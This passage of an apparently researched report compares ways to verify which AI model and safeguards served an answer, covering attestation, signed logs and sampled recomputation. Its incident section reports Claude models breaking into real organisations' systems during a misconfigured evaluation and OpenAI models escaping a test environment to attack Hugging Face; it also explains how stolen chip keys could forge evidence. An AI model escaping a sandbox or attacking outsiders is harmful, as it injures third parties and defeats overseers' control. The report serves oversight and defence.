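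It is also unclear who will lead the technical work. The announcements named the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* reports that both organisations later removed every mention of the coalition from their statements. The software had nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks. Automated systems often download the same package many times, so the download count is weak evidence of use.

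### A test on the wrong network

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a failure that helps show what an attested configuration can add. Anthropic and an outside partner, Irregular, were testing whether Claude could break into simulated companies. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew.

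In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. Opus 4.7 took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

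Attestation could have caught the mistake before the first run if the measured configuration had included the network settings and the reference value had been "no route to the internet". The mismatch would have stopped the test from starting. An attested record would also have shown that the models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally deploys. Anthropic left these out to measure what the underlying model could do, and says they would have blocked the attacks. A score from these runs therefore doesn't describe the product with its safeguards.

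But the cause was a misunderstanding between the two companies. If they had approved the machines' actual settings as the reference, the hardware would have signed the wrong configuration and every check would have passed. The connection might also have depended on a router outside the attested machines. A hash of the prompt would have proved that Claude received the sentence about internet access, but not that the sentence was true. It would be more reliable to have a program inside the environment try to reach an outside address before each run, and to start the run only if the attempt fails.

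A complete log wouldn't have been enough either. Anthropic had the transcripts, but it didn't find the three incidents until July, one day after it started looking. The earliest dates from April.

Anthropic began its review because OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Attestation at start-up would probably not have detected that escape, because the models exploited an unknown software flaw after the test began. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from a US research organisation, adds evidence about the running system to evidence about the hardware and the installed software. The added evidence could reveal tampering with the operating system or a program, but it might still not detect an agent that uses only approved tools to attack someone.

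### Two ways to combine the tools

A provider could run the model in an enclave that signs a record of every response, and put the hashes of those records in a public log. Another option is for an auditor to rerun a random 1% of logged answers while the provider supplies cryptographic proofs for a random 0.1%. Neither combination appears to have published costs, so the table uses rough estimates based on measurements of the parts.

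| | Enclave and signed log | Recomputation and sampled proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Throughput falls by about 1 to 8% | Under 1% extra for reruns and 4 to 5% for proofs, plus about 70% more GPUs to serve an integer model |
| Storage | About 1 terabyte per billion answers, at 1 kilobyte per record | Full inputs and outputs until the auditor has checked the sample |
| Trusted parties | The chip makers and whoever approves the software | An auditor with the weights; for the proofs, only the cryptography and the verifier program |
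| Adversary resisted | An intruder or administrator without physical access to the chips | A provider that often substitutes another model, even if it owns the chips |
| Main gap | Someone who extracts a chip's key can forge reports | Rare changes are likely to escape the sample |

The main burden of the second combination is that Sable's proofs require the provider to serve an integer model. But integer sums are the same in any order, so the auditor could require an exact match instead of allowing for rounding. The combination isn't ready for closed models, because Sable doesn't hide the weights.

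The enclave is the better choice for a customer who worries about intruders or careless updates. It covers every answer and can include the classifiers and routing rules in the measured software. A regulator who distrusts the provider should want reruns as well, since the provider may control the building that houses the chips. The auditor would have to rerun the classifiers and routing along with the model, because rerunning the model alone would provide no evidence about the safeguards.

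### When two tools fail together

Adding a tool helps much less if it relies on the same company or key as the others. Evidence from two companies may not provide a backup either, because each company may vouch for a different part of the machine. For example, a server with an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs needs valid evidence from both companies. If a forger had an independent 1% chance of obtaining each company's keys, they would have about a 2% chance of being able to falsify part of the evidence.

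Suppose instead that two complete servers, each relying on a different chip maker, ran the same request and the hospital accepted an answer only if both supported it. The forger would need both makers' keys, and the chance would fall to 0.01%. This would roughly double the compute, and the 0.01% figure wouldn't hold if one administrator could physically tamper with both machines.

Evidence from different months can also depend on the same key. If the September evaluation ran in an enclave and the hospital's server uses chips from the same maker, someone with that maker's signing key could forge both the evaluation score and the server's attestation. A provider that controls the keys for both the response records and the log could rewrite them together, unless outsiders kept copies of the log's earlier roots.

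An incomplete log defeats reruns and sampled proofs together, and signed records too if the provider also runs servers without an enclave.

Combining an enclave with reruns is still worthwhile, because a stolen chip key doesn't defeat both. A forger could use the key to claim that the evaluated model was running, but a cheaper model's answers would often differ from those the auditor got by rerunning the requests on the evaluated model. The auditor should use its own machines for the reruns, so that the result doesn't depend on the provider's hardware.

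### Ratings

| Use | Adversary | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing that a frontier model's answer came from an evaluated configuration, including its safeguards | The provider | Research | Parts of the chain exist, but no provider appears to have joined them in service |
| Detecting changes to the context around Claude's earlier reasoning | A customer who edits the conversation | Partial | In service, but only Anthropic can check the signatures |
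| Recording an agent's software, policies and tool calls with TRACE | An administrator without physical access to the chips | Research | The format is a developer preview, and an agent's server can't measure a model that runs elsewhere |
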